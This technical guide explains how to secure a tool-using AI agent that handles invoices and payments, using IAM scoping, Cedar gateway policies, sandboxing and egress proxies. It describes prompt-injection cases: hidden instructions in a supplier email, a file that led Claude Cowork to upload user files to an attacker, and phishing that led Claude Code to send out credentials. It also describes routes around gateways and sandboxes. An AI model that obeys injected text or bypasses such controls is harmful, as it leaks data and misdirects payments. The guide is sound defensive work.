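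The invoice company is better off because it can check the amount against its own invoice record, provided the agent can't alter that record first. With full use of update_invoice, a misled agent could raise the amount, replace the bank details and then make a payment that matches the record. The company should therefore not let any agent that can make payments change amounts or bank details. Accountants have long divided these duties among different people for the same reason.

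### How AWS implements the formula

AWS controls access through Identity and Access Management (IAM), whose policies are short documents that allow or deny operations. Several kinds of policy correspond to parts of the formula.

| Part of the formula | AWS mechanism | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An IAM role and its policy | The team that runs the agent |
| Ceiling | A permission boundary on the role, and service control policies for whole accounts | The security team |
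| User and task | A session policy on temporary credentials | The agent's program |
| Explicit denials | A "Deny" statement in any policy | Whoever writes that policy |

A permission boundary sets the maximum permissions a role can have but grants none itself. A session policy works the same way for one set of temporary credentials. Before a tool call, the agent's program requests these credentials through the AssumeRole operation and attaches the session policy, which can only reduce the role's permissions.

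In its sample code, AWS attaches a ready-made policy called ReadOnlyAccess. This would prevent the invoice agent from changing anything, but it could still read every record open to its role. Limiting it to Dana's 40 invoices takes a more specific session policy, such as this one:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:Query"],
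    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-1:111122223333:table/Invoices",
    "Condition": {
      "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {
        "dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["dana#supplier-317"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

"Action" allows two read operations, and "Resource" restricts them to the Invoices table in DynamoDB, AWS's database service. The condition compares the value in the policy with the key DynamoDB uses to group records, as AWS's *How can I restrict an IAM user or role to specific attributes* explains. This table groups invoices by employee and supplier, so one value covers all 40 invoices. If the table used invoice numbers as keys, the policy would have to list all 40 numbers. The policy also omits the "Scan" operation, which reads through a table without specifying a key, so the condition would not restrict it.

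The program should take "dana" from her verified token and look up the supplier itself, because a model that provided these values would be setting its own limits.

A session policy restricts the model but not an attacker who has taken over the agent's program, because the attacker could call AssumeRole without a session policy and get everything the role allows. The permission boundary would still apply, so the security team should set it separately from the agent's code.

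These sessions can't be as short as Dana's five-minute token. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, they last at least 15 minutes, and the maximum is between 1 and 12 hours, depending on the role. An agent that uses one role to assume another gets at most an hour.

AWS also recommends a data perimeter, a set of policies that allow access only by trusted identities, to trusted resources, from expected networks. A thief who stole the agent's credentials couldn't use them from outside those networks, and a misled agent couldn't copy invoices into a stranger's cloud storage. The perimeter covers only cloud resources, so it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the invoices.

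### Grants that bypass the intersection

AWS also has resource-based policies, which complicate the formula. Each is attached to a resource, such as a table or a stored password, and lists who may use it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, a request within one account is allowed if either the role's policy or the resource's policy allows it, unless another policy blocks it.

Whether the permission boundary and session policy still apply depends on whom the resource-based policy names. If it names the agent's role, both still limit the grant. If it names one particular session of that role, neither does, as AWS (2025) sets out in its account of the evaluation order. The policies for the whole organisation apply in either case. For requests within one account, the formula becomes:

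effective permissions = organisation's policies ∩ [((role's policy ∪ grants to the role) ∩ boundary ∩ session policy) ∪ grants to the session] − explicit denials

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* illustrates a gap in these boundaries with a user called Nikhil. His boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the service that stores passwords and keys, but he can still read one of the secrets because a policy on that secret names him. A similar policy on a storage bucket of logs doesn't give him access, because his boundary explicitly denies access to that bucket.

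Someone fixing an urgent fault at the invoice company might add the agent's current session to the policy on the bank's access key. The agent could then read the key, even though its session policy covers only invoices. The company should explicitly deny the agent access to anything it must never reach, because leaving it off the list of permissions isn't enough. The company should also search its resource policies for the agent's name, since reviewing only the role would miss such a grant.

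### Ready-made assistants

The company wrote the program that runs its invoice agent, so the program can request separate credentials for every tool call. The company has less control over ready-made coding assistants such as Claude Code or Kiro, which its developers might use to maintain that program. A developer can choose the assistant's role in a configuration file, but can't make the assistant attach a session policy to each call. AWS calls such assistants configuration-bound and advises customers to set limits on them before running them.

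The security team can create a role for coding assistants that is narrower than any developer's own and put a permission boundary on it, but the developer has to select that role. If she selects her administrator role instead, the boundary has no effect, and putting one on the administrator role would also restrict her own work. Rules that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's can help, but only for calls that go through an MCP server. Many coding assistants can also run commands directly, and only the limits on the role and the account apply to those commands.

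A company that can't change the assistant can still regain some control by running its own MCP server, which can attach a session policy to every call it makes to AWS. Before buying an assistant, the company should ask whether it can use different credentials for different tools. If it can't, the assistant's role needs the permissions for every task, and the scope of impact grows with each added tool.

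### Needs that emerge during the task

All of this assumes the company knows what a task requires. *Trident* sorts requests by how much they depend on material the agent has not yet read. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" doesn't depend on any. Dana's request depends on it a little, because the supplier's answer determines whether the date changes. "Do what Jane's email says" depends on it entirely, so no policy can reliably separate what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote.

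A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might receive. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that uses a common type of GitHub token. The token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires two read-only tools. A narrower token would be safer, but the next task may be to repair code, which requires write access.

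Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much a fixed role leaves exposed. The study used 600 tasks for six departments of an invented company, and each task was labelled with the permissions it needed out of 15. Each permission counted for 1, 2 or 3 points according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's permissions reduced exposure by 27.9%, while limiting them to the permissions a small language model predicted for each task reduced it by 84.4%.

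That second figure includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. In 21 of the 100 test tasks, it withheld a permission the task needed. If the 40 finance employees each made ten requests a day, about 84 of the 400 requests would fail or need someone to step in. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system, which was to withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks with a precision of at least 0.90.

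#### Asking for more along the way

An agent can also start with few permissions and request others when it needs them, but people may approve every request without noticing the few they should refuse. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that the users were careless, since most prompts may have been legitimate. In *Trident*'s tests with planted attacks, fewer than 9% of the requests showed the attacker's action, so a perfect reviewer would also have approved more than 90%.

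Parkinson and colleagues propose making permissions temporary and deducting their use from a budget. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. An agent can hold a permission for at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, so a write permission lasts up to 20 minutes. The permissions an agent holds use up the budget at a rate per minute equal to their total weight times 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. The combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. One of the three gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3, while the system refuses to allow the third. Repeated requests use up the budget faster still.

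The agent can see these prices and may choose a cheaper plan. In a simulated example, it reads some code first, asks for write access only when it has found the fault, and returns the permission after 6 minutes instead of holding it for 20. Nobody has yet tested whether real models would do this. The invoice company would also need exceptions all day, because even Dana's ordinary request combines a supplier's email, a confidential invoice and a message to the outside. The system forbids that combination unless someone approves an exception.

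#### Policies that a model writes for each task

A third approach has a language model write the permissions for each request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software blocks any call that matches no rule. For Dana's request, the first policy might allow read_invoice for number 48213 and read_mail for that supplier's messages. Once the agent has found the supplier's reply, the model might propose a rule allowing send_mail to the supplier's address.

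An SMT solver, a program that can check a logical claim for all possible values at once, then compares the two policies. If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the change counts as a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it counts as an expansion and needs approval. So even a model fooled by instructions injected into an email can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

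Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human reviewer would have had few to check.

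These results depend on the kind of task. In AgentDojo, the agent's next steps depend on material it finds along the way in only 20 of 97 tasks, so a model can often write a good policy from the request alone. *Trident* introduces a harder benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on the same text that contains the attack in 43 of 45 tasks. Trident's own design differs from Progent in what the policy-writing model can read: the user's request, the tool definitions and an administrator's root policy, but never an email or any other tool result. If the agent needs something the policy doesn't cover, its request goes to the user, not back to the model.

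| Defence on ReplanInject | Attacks that succeed if someone approves every request | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% to 68.1% (no approvals involved) | 20.2% to 68.1% |
| Progent | 7.0% to 41.8% | 33.9% to 68.7% |
| Trident | 3.4% to 4.8% | 54.2% to 74.2% |

Across four models, no attack succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, whereas 5.8% to 11.9% still succeeded against Progent. Trident's developers also designed the benchmark, which probably gives their system some advantage. They chose older models because newer ones resist the standard attacks, so the percentages show how much a defence helps when the model itself is easy to fool. Trident is also slower and more expensive than Progent, costing $0.10 to $0.24 per task across the same models, compared with $0.012 to $0.102.

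Other systems narrow permissions at different points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes AgenTRIM, which filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives permissions from separate parts of the user's request. The paper warns that it can be unclear how to divide a request, and that a manipulated request may produce broader permissions than intended. It also asks developers to report wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks their systems stop. Counting only stopped attacks would favor a system that refuses nearly everything.

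### Who checks a policy that a model wrote

A solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it can't check whether the old one suited Dana's request. The first policy is the weak point because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. In most of the tests by Shi and colleagues, it took effect without review. They justify this by saying that the model has read only the user's request at that stage, which they assume to be honest, but the model can still misunderstand an honest request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, and that hostile tool results may loosen those policies during an update.

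A person can review each policy instead. When Shi and colleagues added this step, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. However, they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never permit payments to an unrestricted recipient. An employee in a hurry may be less thorough.

*Trident* gives the solver a more useful basis for comparison, a root policy that an administrator writes before anyone uses the agent. The solver checks that each model-written policy stays within it. The model can select from the administrator's payment rules and tighten them, but it can't write new ones. The check limits the damage from a policy that doesn't fit the task, but it doesn't show that a policy fits. The root policy may also have gaps, since people write it by hand. In a test with one model, replacing the root policy with generic rules raised attack success only from 4.1% to 5.8% when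 someone approved every request.

Fixed prohibitions can also block legitimate work. Noyan derived a set of forbidden permission combinations from the fictional company's written policy. These prohibitions added no measurable protection while the task-reading model was working. Without the model, they reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

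The finance department's requests are probably repetitive enough for the company to avoid much of this. A person can't review 400 policies a day, but can carefully review ten that employees will use thousands of times. The company could write policies by hand for common requests, such as changing a due date or listing overdue invoices, and let code fill in the employee and the supplier. A model could write read-only policies for unusual requests. A payment would always need a handwritten policy, even if the model's version looked reasonable.

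## Checking every tool call outside the model

A payment policy only works if software checks each call against it. That software has to run outside the model, because an email can override any instruction in the model's input. AWS calls this principle "deterministic external controls" and the result a security box. The box must always give the same answer to the same request, and everything the agent sends or receives must pass through it.

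The agent's own program, which already runs the model's tool calls, could also check them, but an attacker who took over that program could switch the checks off. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* adds that rules scattered across many agents and tools are hard to audit. Scattered rules are a minor problem for one agent with five tools, but a bigger one once the procurement department builds a second agent that also makes payments.

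Companies therefore often use a gateway, a service between agents and tools that authenticates, checks and records each call. The gateway uses a policy engine, software that allows or denies each request by applying written rules, without involving the model. AWS expects that specialised agents may eventually replace some of these fixed rules. That would bring back part of the problem, since a supervising model that reads the same email may be deceived in the same way. It would be safer to keep the rules and let the supervising model only block additional calls.

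### One payment through the gateway

Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay invoice 48213, which is for $1,800. The model returns a create_payment call with the invoice number and an amount of 180,000 cents. The agent's program sends the call to the gateway, which handles it in seven steps.

1. **Authenticate.** The gateway checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it names this gateway as its audience.
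2. **Identify the user and the agent.** The gateway takes "dana" and "invoice-agent" from the signed token. It ignores any names in the model's arguments.
3. **Validate the parameters.** The invoice number must have the right form, the amount must be a positive whole number, and there must be no other fields. A call that includes a bank account number fails here.
4. **Apply the policy.** The policy engine returns "allow" or "deny".
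5. **Execute.** If the answer is "allow", the gateway exchanges the token for one that works only at the payment service, and sends the call on.
6. **Filter the result.** The payment service might return the supplier's bank details and the company's balance. The gateway passes on only a reference number and a status, because anything else would enter the model's input and could end up in an email.
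7. **Record.** The gateway logs the user, the agent, the arguments, the decision and the rule that determined it. It also logs denied calls, since a series of them may be the first sign of an attack.

Some of these checks no longer need special software. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required each HTTP request to give its method and tool name in headers, which an ordinary firewall can read without parsing the message body. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that, in most cases it had seen, companies never wrote rules based on the method or tool name before the change. A firewall can now block create_payment for a whole group of agents, but the $5,000 limit still needs software that reads the arguments. Anyone relying on the tool name in the header also needs to check that it matches the one in the body.

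### A small policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access rules, developed by AWS. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests, depending on the principal, the action, the resource and the context. In the previous section's example, the invoice agent's role allowed payments of up to $10,000, while the ceiling for all agents was $5,000. In Cedar, these limits could look like this:

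```cedar
permit (
  principal in Group::"payers",
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource == Gateway::"finance"
)
when {
  context.agent == "invoice-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 1000000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_payment",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 500000
};
```

Dana is in the "payers" group, and the gateway fills in "context.agent" from the token. The model supplies only the values under "context.input". Suppose a supplier's email mentions a late fee and misleads the model into attempting a $7,500 payment.

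| | Dana's payment | The payment with the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 180,000 cents | 750,000 cents |
| Permit rule | Matches | Matches |
| Forbid rule | Does not match | Matches |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The second payment fails because a matching forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Cedar also denies a request if no rule matches, so a colleague outside the "payers" group can't pay anything.

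A third property described in Cedar's documentation is that the engine skips any rule that causes an error. If a call arrived without an amount, both rules above would cause errors, and Cedar would deny the call. But if someone later added a permit rule that didn't mention the amount, Cedar would apply that rule, skip the forbid rule and allow the call. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour so that one faulty rule couldn't block every request in an application. The invoice company's gateway therefore has to validate the parameters before it applies the policy.

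Cedar has no loops, which keeps checks fast and lets software analyse the rules mathematically. AWS's analysis tool can find a rule that never matches because it requires a customer to be in two mutually exclusive categories. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions, and an editor changes the exception so that it covers only orders above 200 items. The tool shows that the new policy allows more than the old one, such as a discount on 73 limited-edition items, even though the added condition looks stricter.

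The analysis can't show whether a consistent rule matches what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which a user may process refunds of $500 or less, but the sample rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The company can catch such errors by testing calls at each limit and just above it.

The gateway can also use the policy to hide tools that a caller is never allowed to call. This reduces mistakes, but the gateway still has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because a supplier's email could mention create_payment by name. AWS's claim that a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists is therefore too strong.

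### The gateway, the tool server and the downstream system

The agent's payment call passes through the gateway, then the server that offers the tool, and then the payment service. The company can check the call at any of these points, but different information is available at each.

| | Gateway | Tool server | Downstream system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | User, agent, tool and arguments, for every call that passes through it | The same for its own tools, plus the exact request it is about to make | The invoice, earlier payments and the balance, whichever route a request takes |
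| Information missing | The data behind the tool, and any call that bypasses the gateway | Calls to other servers | The agent's other calls, and often the agent's identity |
| Cost | Another service to run, and a short delay on each call | Rules that developers must write and maintain in every server | Changes to systems that may be old or belong to a vendor |

The gateway is the best place for rules that apply to every agent, such as the $5,000 ceiling, but it doesn't have the invoice. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules at AWS's gateway can refer to the caller, the tool, the gateway and the tool's input, but companies can't add other kinds of data. If the misled model tries to pay $4,900 for Dana's $1,800 invoice, both Cedar rules give the same result as before, and the gateway allows the call. The payment service can compare the amount with the invoice and refuse the payment.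 It can also check whether someone has already paid the invoice.

Another reason to keep the downstream check is that some requests never reach the gateway. A developer's script, another department's program or an attacker with a stolen credential may call the payment service directly. AWS used to require separate permissions for using its managed MCP servers but now relies on downstream checks. The server authenticates the request and forwards it to the service behind it, which decides whether to allow it.

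The tool server is a reasonable place for checks that depend on how a tool works. For example, a read_invoice server that builds a database query can make sure the query contains Dana's name. If the company can't put checks everywhere, it should start with the downstream system, because every route to the money goes through it.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

A classifier is a model that estimates whether a text belongs to some category, such as malicious instructions or confidential data. It can detect things that are hard to express as a rule. For example, the Cedar policy cannot detect that an email to a legitimate supplier contains another supplier's prices. A classifier might detect this, but it might also miss the leak or block a harmless message.

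ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's account of its own products, gives figures for defences that depend on models. On a benchmark of attacks on agents, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5% to 6%. The second figure is more relevant because an attacker can email the invoice company 100 times. Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions so that users have fewer to approve, catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so about one in six gets through.

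These defences are worth having and are likely to improve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A fixed limit on payments restricts the damage even when the classifier is wrong.

The two methods now often appear in the same policy. In June 2026, AWS announced that rules at its gateway could use the results of classifiers for prompt injection and sensitive data (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A rule might forbid send_mail when the estimated risk of an attack is high. The engine applies this rule the same way every time, but the estimate can still be wrong, so the rule is no more reliable than the classifier. The company should use these estimates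 to refuse calls or send them for review, never to permit a payment that the fixed rules would deny.

### Admitting a tool

The gateway can enforce rules about create_payment only if the tool does what its description says. Someone therefore has to decide which tools the gateway offers. AWS recommends a register of approved MCP servers that records how each should behave, and monitoring for servers that nobody approved. An entry for the payment tool might look like this:

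| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the payments team |
| Version | Payment server 2.3.1, with a fingerprint of its code |
| Description | A fingerprint of the approved text and list of arguments |
| Permitted agents | The invoice agent |
| Expected connections | The payment service and nothing else |
| Next review | After any change, and at least every three months |

The owner answers questions about the tool and decides whether to accept an update. Without an owner, the approval tends to remain in place after everyone has forgotten why the company gave it.

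Pinning a version means running exactly the code that someone reviewed. Without pinning, an attacker who takes over a trusted project can send malicious code to everyone who uses it. AWS tells customers to verify the origin and integrity of MCP servers, but a sample configuration in the same article uses the label "@latest", which installs the newest version. This is convenient for a demonstration but a poor example to follow for an agent that makes payments.

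Pinning also keeps an old version's known flaws in place. AWS (2026) warns that companies can't control when employees update servers on their own machines, so some employees continue to run vulnerable versions. The company should scan pinned versions for new vulnerabilities and give the owner a deadline for replacing them. AWS re:Post's *Secure Your AI Agents on AWS (Part 2)* covers both scanning and code signing, which lets the company reject code that its own reviewers have not signed.

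The company can't pin the code of a server that someone else operates, because the operator can change it behind the same address. But the company can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and compare it whenever the gateway fetches the tool list. If the description of read_invoice changes to include "first call send_mail", the fingerprint changes too, and the gateway can withhold the tool until the owner has reviewed it. This check misses changes in behaviour that leave the description the same, such as a mail server starting to copy messages to a stranger. If the company runs the server, limiting the server's network connections is a better defence against such changes.

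MCP servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels annotations, and they help a reviewer sort a long list of tools. But the server's author writes them, and a malicious author can label a destructive tool as read-only, so the gateway shouldn't skip a check because of a label.

### Routes around the gateway

Suppose a developer gives the invoice agent a sixth tool, run_code, so it can make spreadsheets for Dana. The model can now write a script that connects to the payment service directly. The gateway may log that the agent ran some code, but it never receives a create_payment call, so neither Cedar rule applies.

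A browser with a saved login for the bank's website creates a similar problem, because the agent can pay someone by filling in a form. A tool server on Dana's machine may also bypass the gateway, because the agent starts it locally and it can use whatever credentials are stored there.

#### AWS's markers for agent calls

AWS can mark agent requests that pass through one of its managed MCP servers. It adds two context keys, which access rules can check. It sets "aws:ViaAWSMCPService" to true and "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP" to the name of the server. Callers can't forge these keys because AWS adds them itself.

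Suppose a developer maintains the invoice database with a coding assistant that uses her own role. She sometimes has to delete test records, but the assistant should never delete anything. This rule makes the distinction:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "dynamodb:DeleteItem",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

The rule blocks deletions through the managed server and doesn't affect the developer's direct requests. But if the assistant runs AWS's command-line program in its shell, the request goes straight to the database with her credentials and without the key. AWS acknowledges that only the limits on her role apply in that case.

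The assistant could also delete records indirectly, by using the managed server to start a cloud function that deletes them. The function runs under its own role, so its request to the database doesn't carry the marker either. The company has to check what each function can do before letting an agent start it.

For a role that only agents use, the company can instead allow database operations only when "aws:CalledViaAWSMCP" names the approved server, and grant the role nothing else. A request from a shell command then fails because it lacks that key. This wouldn't work for the developer's own role because it would also block her direct requests.

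Small differences in these rules can change what they block. A sample rule AWS published in March 2026 denies requests when the server's name differs from a given value. AWS's access system treats a missing name as different, so the rule also blocks people who call the service directly. A corrected version in another AWS article denies a request only if it also came through a managed server. AWS also warns that deny rules based on its earlier MCP permissions, such as "aws-mcp:InvokeMcp", no longer have any effect, so a company that wrote one may wrongly believe it is still protected.

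A company that manages its own MCP server has to add its own markers, called session tags, when the server requests credentials. These tags work in a similar way, but they are only as trustworthy as the server's code.

#### Removing general-purpose tools

The simplest way to close a side route is to remove the tool that opens it. The invoice agent doesn't need a shell to change due dates. If Dana wants spreadsheets, the developer can replace run_code with an export_invoices tool that accepts a date range and returns a file. Unlike run_code, the export tool can't make payments, but this approach takes more work, and the next unusual request may need another tool.

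Some agents need to run code. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a way to limit what that code can do during system maintenance. Agents write scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can read a log or restart a service only by calling an operation that the software provides, and the software checks each operation against a Cedar policy. This approach works only for tasks that those operations cover.

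#### Isolating the code

If the agent keeps a general-purpose tool, the company should run it in an environment that contains as little as possible. Anthropic's deployment guide compares several methods. The kernel, the core of an operating system, matters because a flaw in a shared kernel may let code escape.

| Method | How it separates the code | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Restricts the files and network addresses that a process can use | Shares the host's kernel |
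| Container | Gives the code its own view of files, processes and the network | Shares the host's kernel |
| gVisor | Handles most requests to the kernel in a separate layer | Slows some work down |
| Virtual machine | Gives the code its own kernel | Depends on the software that runs the virtual machine |

Strong isolation can be fast and use little memory. Firecracker, which AWS uses for its agents, can start a small virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

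The boundary has to enclose everything the agent can start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover tool servers or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. To restrict those too, a company has to run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox. Isolation must also begin before the agent processes a project's settings. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust it. In one case, those settings could contain a command that ran at startup.

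#### Limiting outbound connections

Isolated code can still leak invoices if it can connect to any address. Anthropic's guide describes a container that can reach the network only through a proxy, which permits a short list of destinations. For the invoice agent's program, that list may need only the gateway and the model's provider.

Configuring programs to use the proxy isn't enough, because some ignore that setting and will bypass the list of permitted sites if the container has another connection. Without one, they can't connect. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's sandbox tool relies on the destination name the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so malicious code may be able to name a permitted site while reaching a different one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can prevent this, but the company then has to manage certificates and protect the decrypted data.

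A proxy that checks only the destination can still let data reach an attacker who has an account there. In an attack that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file made Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the agent needed Anthropic's address for its normal work. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only the session token issued to that agent's virtual machine, so the agent could no longer use someone else's account. The invoice company would face the same problem if it allowed direct connections to a file-sharing service where its suppliers and an attacker may both have accounts.

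#### Keeping credentials outside

The proxy can also add passwords and keys to requests as they leave, so the isolated environment never contains them. Like a credential vault, this prevents an attacker from copying a key, but not from using it through the agent. The company should also check the files it makes available to the agent, because even read-only access to source code can expose keys stored in it.

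An exercise at Anthropic shows why checking tool calls outside the model is better than expecting the model to recognise theft. A simulated phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to find AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the legitimate user, so a filter for malicious emails or web pages wouldn't have detected it. All 25 attempts would have failed if the credentials had been outside the sandbox or the proxy had blocked the address.

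These limits can also make an agent more pleasant to use. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work freely inside the sandbox.

### If the gateway fails

If a company sends every call through one gateway and the gateway stops working, all the company's agents lose their tools. For payments, an outage is better than letting calls through unchecked, and Dana can still pay urgent invoices by hand. The company should make sure nobody adds an emergency route around the gateway and then forgets to remove it.

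The company can reduce the risk of an outage by running several copies of the gateway. The current version of MCP has no protocol-level sessions, so any copy can handle any request. AWS recommends limiting how many requests each user or tool can generate, and rejecting some requests when the whole system is overloaded. Without these limits, one agent stuck in a loop could use up the gateway's capacity for everyone.

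A bad rule is a more serious problem than an outage because all copies apply it. Before changing a rule, the company can use Cedar's comparison tool to see what the new version allows. With AWS's engine, it can also run a new rule in log-only mode, which records the rule's decisions without enforcing them. Neither measure helps if an attacker takes over the gateway, because the attacker could then approve any call and only the downstream checks would remain. This is a strong reason not to give the gateway a shared account that can read all 200,000 invoices.

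A company could instead put the same rules in every agent and tool server. That avoids a single point of failure, but a rule may be missing or out of date in some of them. For a company with more than a few agents, a gateway with independent downstream checks is probably the better choice. Central control also helps in an emergency, because one forbid rule can stop every tool call that passes through the gateway, as AWS shows in its sample policies.

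### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

The other main objection to a gateway is that an ordinary policy checks one call at a time. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer's account, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Each call is valid by itself. The same is true when the invoice agent reads a stranger's email, opens a confidential invoice and sends a message.

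In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. A rule can require that something has already happened, count how often it happened or add up amounts. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. The invoice company could forbid send_mail to outside addresses after the agent has read a confidential invoice, or cap the total amount paid in a session.

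Totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when they arrive, and the agent spends $6,000. A rule that adds up requests denies the third.

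These rules apply only within one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the count restarts whenever the agent's program starts a new session. With a cap of $15,000 per session, an agent could spend $150,000 across ten sessions. In AWS's service, the history also covers at most 24 hours, and changing one of these rules ends the active sessions, so the sessions that replace them start with no history. The company should enforce each employee's daily payment limit in the payment service, which has a record of all payments regardless of session.

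A gateway that enforces rules about history also loses some of the advantages of a simpler one. The engine has to store earlier calls reliably and share them between copies of the gateway, and evaluation can take longer as the history grows. InfoQ reports that Cedar's formal analysis can't be used on a set of policies that includes such rules. A few of these rules are still worth the trouble for the invoice company, particularly one that blocks outgoing mail after the agent has read confidential records. But that rule relies on the order of the calls and can't detect whether a stranger's email influenced what the agent wrote.

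## Keeping untrusted content from steering data and actions

Suppose Dana asks the agent to answer the questions her suppliers emailed her this morning. Two of these suppliers, Northfield and Brightwater, compete with each other. The agent has to read her mail, look up invoices from both companies and reply to both. Northfield's email ends with a request for the prices on Brightwater's latest invoice, written in white text on a white background.

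If the model follows that line, none of the agent's permissions stops it. The agent may read the invoice because it is one of Dana's 5,000, and it may write to Northfield because Northfield is on the supplier list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that permission to send email is enough to leak data, because an injected instruction can make the agent put the data in a plausible message. A gateway rule could block outgoing mail once the agent has read a confidential invoice, but it would also block every honest reply. The company needs a rule that depends on the data being sent, so that Northfield can receive its own invoices but not Brightwater's.

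### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three properties in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Checking whether an agent has all three is a quick test of whether it is exposed to this kind of attack.

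Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his test. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three has to work under human approval or another reliable check.

| Tool | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
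|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Private data and untrusted content | A and B |
| read_invoice | Private data, and untrusted content in the suppliers' wording | A and B |
| update_invoice | Nothing by itself | B and C |
| send_mail | External communication | C |
| create_payment | Nothing, unless the payment reference can carry text | B and C |

The five tools together fail both tests. If the company removes send_mail, the trifecta is incomplete, but an email could still lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details or pay the wrong invoice. The remaining tools still fail the Rule of Two because C includes changes inside the company. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, considers the Rule of Two an improvement on his own test for that reason.

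Removing send_mail may not stop data from leaking. Willison points out that the web address of an image or link can also carry stolen data. If Dana's chat window displays images from any site, the agent's answer to her could leak an invoice.

Meta originally labeled each pair of properties in its diagram "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input and the ability to change things can together cause harm, even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On that reading, an agent that can use update_invoice on the real database always has property B.

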